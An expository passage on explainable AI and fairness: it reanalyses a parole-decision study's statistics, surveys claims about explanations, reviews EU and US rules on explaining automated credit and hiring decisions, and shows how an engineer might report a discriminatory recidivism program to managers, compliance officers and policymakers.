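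The 48 participants were Americans without special expertise, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Each decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from altered COMPAS records, in which criminal histories were equally distributed across race and sex. Everyone decided without help, with advice from an AI, and with that advice plus the bias chart, in an order that varied between participants.

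The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for black and white candidates, regardless of its direction. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without help to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

However, the participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Half of the candidates in each condition were black, so the gaps are based on 4, 8 and 16 decisions per racial group. One extra mistake about one group changes the gap by 25 percentage points when there are 4 decisions per group, but by only about 6 when there are 16. Even an unbiased person would therefore tend to have a smaller gap in the conditions with more decisions.

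To estimate this effect, suppose a participant has a 60% chance of being right about anyone, whatever their race. Over n decisions about one group, the share of right answers has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / n, or 0.24 / n. The variance of the difference between two groups is twice that, 0.48 / n. If the difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, its average size is about 0.8 times its standard deviation:

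average gap from chance ≈ 0.8 × √(0.48 / n)

For n = 4 this is 0.8 × √0.12 = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. The table also gives exact figures, which come from adding up the probabilities of every possible pair of scores.

| Condition | Decisions per group | Chance gap, approximate | Chance gap, exact | Actual gap by race | Actual gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 28 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
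| AI advice | 8 | 20 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 16 | 14 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would therefore produce nearly the whole fall. None of the actual gaps is larger than we would expect from unbiased people, so these averages give no clear evidence that the participants were biased to begin with. Chance would also explain why the gap between men and women fell by about as much as the gap by race, although the chart described only racial bias.

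The actual gaps in the two conditions with advice are somewhat smaller than chance predicts, so the chart may have had a small effect. But the formula probably slightly overstates the gap expected by chance, because participants who lean strongly towards one answer will have smaller gaps than it predicts. For example, half of the candidates in each racial group had reoffended, so a participant who denied everyone parole would be right about half of each group and have no gap.

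Daish and colleagues knew that the unequal numbers of decisions might matter. Before the study, they simulated this with artificial data and found that the added variability was not significant. They don't say which measure they simulated. Their conclusion would be right for average accuracy, because extra decisions make that average more precise without raising or lowering it. The same is true of a gap that keeps its plus or minus sign, but not of one that ignores the sign, because random differences in opposite directions then no longer cancel out. They ignored the sign so that participants with opposite biases would not cancel each other out, which is a sensible aim, but the resulting measure needs equal numbers of decisions.

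Another result may have a similar problem. Among the candidates whom participants denied parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45% without help to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. But half of all candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would give 50%, and it is odd that people who were 60% accurate overall did worse than that. This may be because some participants denied parole to nobody in one of the groups. If the researchers recorded these cases as 0%, the average would be lowest in the condition with the fewest decisions.

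The researchers could answer much of this with the existing data. For each participant, they could repeatedly draw balanced sets of eight decisions from the longer conditions and recalculate the gap. If the chart worked, the gap should still be well below 26.6 points. A new study should give every condition the same number of decisions, preferably 32 or more, and keep the sign of each person's gap. It should also include a condition with an equally detailed chart that contains no information about bias, to check whether people simply take more care when they have more to read.

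When the study tested understanding, participants on average identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, which Daish and colleagues call a high degree of understanding. But if the questions had only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The chart also lowered the tool's usability score to 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for advice alone and 76 without help.

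The advice was right only half the time, and the amount of bias shown in the chart was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so using either could not have made participants more accurate. A chart that describes a real model might be more helpful, or it might lead people to accept the model's biases, as in the loan experiment.

### Claims about explanations and fairness

The experiments support explanations much less than one would expect from the wider literature. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles and found seven typical claims about how explanations benefit fairness. One is that explanations help to achieve fairness of an unspecified kind. Three concern measurable fairness: that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources and reduce it. The other three concern people's views: that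 explanations inform their judgements of fairness, make them consider a system fairer, and help them put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

Deck and colleagues find many of these claims vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. They point out that one can check approval rates without any explanation, and that a perfectly transparent model may still be unfair. If a regulator only wants equal outcomes, asking people to judge an explanation may be unnecessary and even misleading. A company may also be able to present whichever of several equally accurate models has the most innocent-looking explanation.

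They also object to treating any use of a protected attribute as unfair. The insurer in the red-car example needed race to set fair prices. Similarly, a college may need a protected attribute to interpret test scores fairly, because richer groups can more easily afford to retake the test. Someone who sees only that the model uses the attribute might reject the model for the wrong reason. Schoeffer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people objected less to such features after learning that using them equalised error rates.

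According to the survey, anyone who makes such a claim should specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the explanation is supposed to improve it, and who benefits. The loan experiment shows why this is good advice. Explanations helped people recognise unfairness when the model used sex, but not when it used a proxy, and they didn't make decisions fairer in either case.

Later work has mostly extended this criticism. Deck, Schomäcker and Speith (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, distinguish eight fairness goals and discuss how explanations could help with each at different stages of an AI system's life. They also discuss how explanations can themselves be unfair, for example when they are less accurate for one group or when they hide that one group would need more effort to reverse a refusal. Popoola and Sheppard argue that researchers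 should study the fairness of explanations as a subject in its own right. Their claim that all previous surveys reduced it either to fair outcomes or to the quality of explanations is too sweeping, given Deck and colleagues' earlier discussion.

### Who took part

Most of the evidence comes from people who would never have to approve or repair a model.

| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
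| Dodge and colleagues | 160 crowd workers | rate the fairness of reoffending predictions |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | 600 lay people | identify professors and teachers |
| Goyal and colleagues | 350 lay people | predict loan repayment |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 lay people | decide on parole |
| Verheyden and colleagues | 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers | find bias in job suggestions |

Only the 35 HR employees, about 3% of these 1,228 people, were recruited for their profession. They had to be involved in hiring decisions or in work on ethics or inclusion, so some were probably managers, but the study doesn't report managers' results separately. None of the five studies set out to recruit compliance officers or public officials, and the people who tested FairLay-ML were students.

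It is hard to guess how the results would differ for these professionals. A compliance officer may have weeks to examine a model, colleagues to consult, and legal training that helps them recognise a proxy. None of the participants had to answer for a wrong decision. People who do might take more care, but they may also feel more pressure to accept a model their employer has already bought.

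## Writing the explanation for managers, compliance officers and policymakers

An engineer who has found a discriminatory rule in a model has to explain it to people who did not run the test. A product manager has to decide whether to release the model, repair it first or withdraw it. A compliance officer has to decide whether the company has broken a rule and what to record. A policymaker has to decide whether the finding is part of a pattern that calls for new regulation.

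Several laws already require companies to explain automated decisions, but mostly to the person affected and one decision at a time.

### European rules on explanations

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court decided that the customer could ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information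 to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant how many years of experience would have got them the job. The Court did not require companies to check what would have happened if the person's sex or race had been different.

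Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, though the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems for judging individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

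It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in fields such as credit and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which formally applies already. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 gives nobody a right to an explanation until that rule applies. The amended Act also exempts systems in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. Read literally, this exemption would let a bank keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, although its duties under the GDPR would remain.

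The same regulation made it easier to test for bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed companies to process *special categories* of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary GDPR rules. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The permission now also covers companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems.

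To rely on the permission, the company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to anyone else, and record why it needed the data. A simple pair test can use invented records, so it may not justify collecting customers' race. Finding out which permitted features act as proxies for race is more likely to require real data.

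The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. This could make it harder to repeat the test when the model or its users change, so the compliance officer should agree with the engineer on what "corrected" means before anyone deletes the data. Companies that merely use a system have no obligation under Article 4a to look for bias.

### American rules on reasons and disparities

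Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender has to name the main factors, such as high card balances compared with credit limits, and usually lists no more than four. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Whether a disparity is illegal is a separate question. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. If changing only the sex field in a record reverses the decision, the model uses sex directly, which is evidence of disparate treatment. The hiring program uses college rank instead of ethnicity, so its discriminatory pairs would mainly support a claim of disparate impact. However,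 it would also be disparate treatment if an employer chose college rank to exclude an ethnic group.

The federal government has been moving away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. The order did not repeal any law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. A compliance officer at a lender should check the current text of Regulation B and state law before deciding what a proxy means for the company.

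States and cities have added their own rules:

- California has applied its employment discrimination law explicitly to automated tools since October 2025, and employers must keep the related data for four years. Under separate privacy rules, companies that use technology in place of human judgement for important decisions must be able to explain its logic and outcome on request from January 2027.
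- Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.
- New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, which compares selection rates by sex and race. A tool with the same fault as the imaginary bank with green and purple applicants would pass, because its selection rates would be equal.

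### What a correct notice leaves out

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 50 points, based partly on the kinds of shops an applicant uses, which differ between men and women. The table compares a woman the lender refused with her counterpart, a man with the same finances but a purchase history adjusted for the change of sex.

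| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Refused woman | Her counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Card balances | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Purchase history | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 48 | 51 |

The notice tells the woman that she has spent too little time in her job and that her income is too low. Both reasons are correct, since these are her only shortfalls. But her counterpart has the same shortfalls and gets the loan. The two decisions differ because of purchase history, which the notice doesn't mention because the woman's score for it is average.

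Suppose another woman has the same record except that she gets only 12 points for card balances. She has 41 points and her counterpart has 44, so the lender would refuse both. She receives the same notice as the first woman, although her sex made no difference to the decision.

The notice is a simple feature attribution that uses an average successful borrower as its baseline instead of the woman's counterpart. A compliance officer therefore can't treat a file of accurate notices as evidence that a model is fair. If the lender can lawfully build counterparts, it could also run the model on them and store the applicant's and the counterpart's results with each notice.

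### One finding for three readers

Akash and colleagues found 206 discriminatory cases in PG2, a recidivism program short enough to show how an engineer might adapt one finding for different readers.

Suppose a company wants to sell this program to a county court. The product manager works for the company, the compliance officer for the court and the policymaker for the state. The engineer could write to the product manager:

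> We should not release this program until we have repaired it. It predicts a new arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but not for women of that age with three or fewer prior offences. In our test, changing the person's sex reversed the prediction for 206 of 6,908 defendants, or 3%. The cause is the first line of the program, which applies only to men. We are certain because we checked the code and ran every case twice. We can remove the fault by sending these cases to a reviewer, without delaying anyone else. If each review takes half an hour, that is 103 hours of work for every 6,908 defendants. Deleting the first line would avoid this work, but we have not measured how it would affect accuracy. We have not tested whether the program discriminates by race.

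The compliance officer needs to know what kind of discrimination this is and what evidence exists:

> The program uses defendants' sex directly. Among people aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences, it predicts a new arrest for men but not for women. This group made up 206 of the 6,908 defendants in our test, about 3 in every 100. The fault is in the written rules, so anyone can confirm it by reading them or by changing the sex in a record. We recommend asking a lawyer whether the court may use sex in this way. Until you have an answer, a person should decide these cases and record the reasons. We have kept the program version, the test data and both predictions for each of the 206 people. We have not tested for racial discrimination or checked whether reviewers would treat men and women equally. The program also treats young people differently from older ones, which may need separate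 legal advice.

It is not obvious whether the law allows a risk score to use gender. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score that took gender into account, partly because using gender made the score more accurate. But the court did not decide whether this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the defendant had based his challenge on due process.

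For the policymaker, a single program matters mainly as an example:

> A program for predicting new arrests gives different results for young men and young women with similar criminal records. This affected 206 of 6,908 defendants in data from one Florida county, all aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences. The software that wrote the program probably included sex because it helped to predict past arrests, and nothing in its settings prevented this. We are certain about the fault in this program, but we have not tested others, so we do not know how common such faults are. You could require sellers to test each program by changing the sex in every record. The test is cheap, but it would miss programs that discriminate through other information. Having people decide the affected cases would add reviews for about 3% of defendants here, though the share could differ elsewhere. We have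 not studied how much judges rely on the predictions.

The facts are the same in all three accounts, but their weight as evidence differs. The test of one program is conclusive for a manager deciding whether to sell it, but weak evidence for a policymaker who wants to know about a whole market. The accounts should also explain the cause at different levels of detail, because the manager needs to know which line to change and the policymaker needs to know why software would write such a line.

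The accounts all omit the rule's 100% confidence, because a manager might take it to mean that the engineer is completely sure of the whole finding.

The 3% figure could also mislead if it appeared alone, because readers might take the fault for an occasional error. The figure is a share of all defendants, but the prediction depends on sex for everyone in the affected group. Each account therefore also describes that group.

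### What gets lost in a short account

PG2 is unusually easy to summarise because one rule describes every known case. For a neural network, an engineer may have to choose one rule from several hundred. Akash and colleagues' results for two networks trained on Adult Census show how much a summary based on one rule can leave out.

| | AC11 | AC6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 457 | 455 |
| Conditions in best rule | 3 | 2 |
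| Confidence of best rule | 100% | 100% |
| Known cases covered by best rule | 66% | 23% |
| Known cases covered by the other rules | 14% | 30% |
| Known cases covered by no rule | 20% | 47% |

Each network's best rule can be stated clearly in one sentence of a report, and AC6's is the simpler of the two. But a manager who read only AC6's rule would learn about fewer than a quarter of the known cases, and might approve a guardrail that doesn't address the rest. The engineer should add a sentence such as "This rule describes 23 of every 100 cases we found, and we have no description for another 47." The engineer should also state that these cases came from a search, not from real applicants.

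Readers can also mistake a description for a cause. A manager who saw only PG2's rule, which doesn't mention sex, might conclude that the program was unfair to young people and try to remove age. HyFair's rule for the network AC2, with its apparently arbitrary list of six countries, is even more likely to mislead.

An engineer can reduce this risk by choosing verbs and conjunctions carefully. "The fault occurs among people aged 20 or under" describes where the fault is. "The fault occurs because the first line applies only to men" states a cause, and should appear only if somebody has read the code, or has changed that line and run the program again. If the cause is a guess, the account should include the word "probably" and the reason for the guess.

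Averages can hide the people who are worst affected. Suppose changing an applicant's sex moves the predicted risk of default by 1 percentage point for 990 people and by 40 points for the other 10. The average change is about 1.4 points, which sounds harmless. A better account would say how many people would get a different decision and describe the most severe case separately.

A European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers takes a similar approach to different kinds of harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each fundamental right on a four-level scale. They don't use numerical scores or average the results across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't offset a serious risk of discrimination. But researchers could still average over people when they rate a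 single right, so they need to consider the worst-affected people in each rating.

### Formats, drafts and checks

FairAware, the hiring dashboard by Verheyden and colleagues, is one of the few formats that researchers have both designed with practitioners and tested. The team met every two weeks with a company of more than 15,000 employees, and interviewed inclusion experts, HR staff and a job seeker. Because of these conversations, the dashboard shows an overall score first and lets users open the details when they want them. Each metric has a one-sentence explanation, an example, a strength and a limitation.

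In a later pilot with five people, some misread a metric because of the example that illustrated it, so the researchers rewrote the examples with groups of unequal size. Participants also missed warnings that a group was too small for reliable results. The final dashboard hides the results for such groups and shows "not enough data" instead.

Hiding results for small groups protects people's privacy and prevents users from reading too much into a few cases, but it is a poor choice for discriminatory pairs. An approval rate based on four people is unreliable, but if changing their recorded sex reverses the decision for each of the four, the model has discriminated against them, however small the group is. The engineer can report such cases by describing the change in the decision and leaving out unusual personal details that could identify someone.

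The test of FairAware supports only part of this format. Most users found the worst-affected group, but their quiz scores were low, so a written account probably shouldn't depend on readers knowing what a metric means. For example, "The program would have approved her if she had been a man" needs less explanation than "what-if fairness: 12%".

A language model could draft the three accounts from the engineer's results, which would save time for a company with many models to report on. The main danger is in the sentence about the likely reason. Given AC2's list of six countries, a language model could easily produce a convincing economic or cultural explanation for a grouping that was probably an accident. It could also turn "we have not tested for racial discrimination" into the much stronger claim "we found no racial discrimination".

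The engineer could guard against both by having a program copy the counts, the rule and the list of missing tests directly from the results, so that the language model writes only the sentences around them. Someone who knows the test should then compare every stated cause with the evidence for it. The company should keep the original results with the draft so that somebody else can check the summary against them.

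People outside the company may also read that record. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems, and are entitled to it in accessible language. They would need enough detail to repeat the test, including the model version, how the engineer built the counterfactuals and any cases left out.

Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Parliament and Council removed the duty to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building checks on understanding into fairness tools before people use them for more important decisions. A written account can include a similar check. Before the product manager approves the repair of PG2, the engineer could ask the manager who is worse off under the current program,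 and what will happen to a 19-year-old woman with no prior offences after the repair. The correct answer to the second question is that the guardrail will send her case to a reviewer, who will decide it. If the manager answers that the program will now treat her like a man, the engineer needs to explain the repair again.
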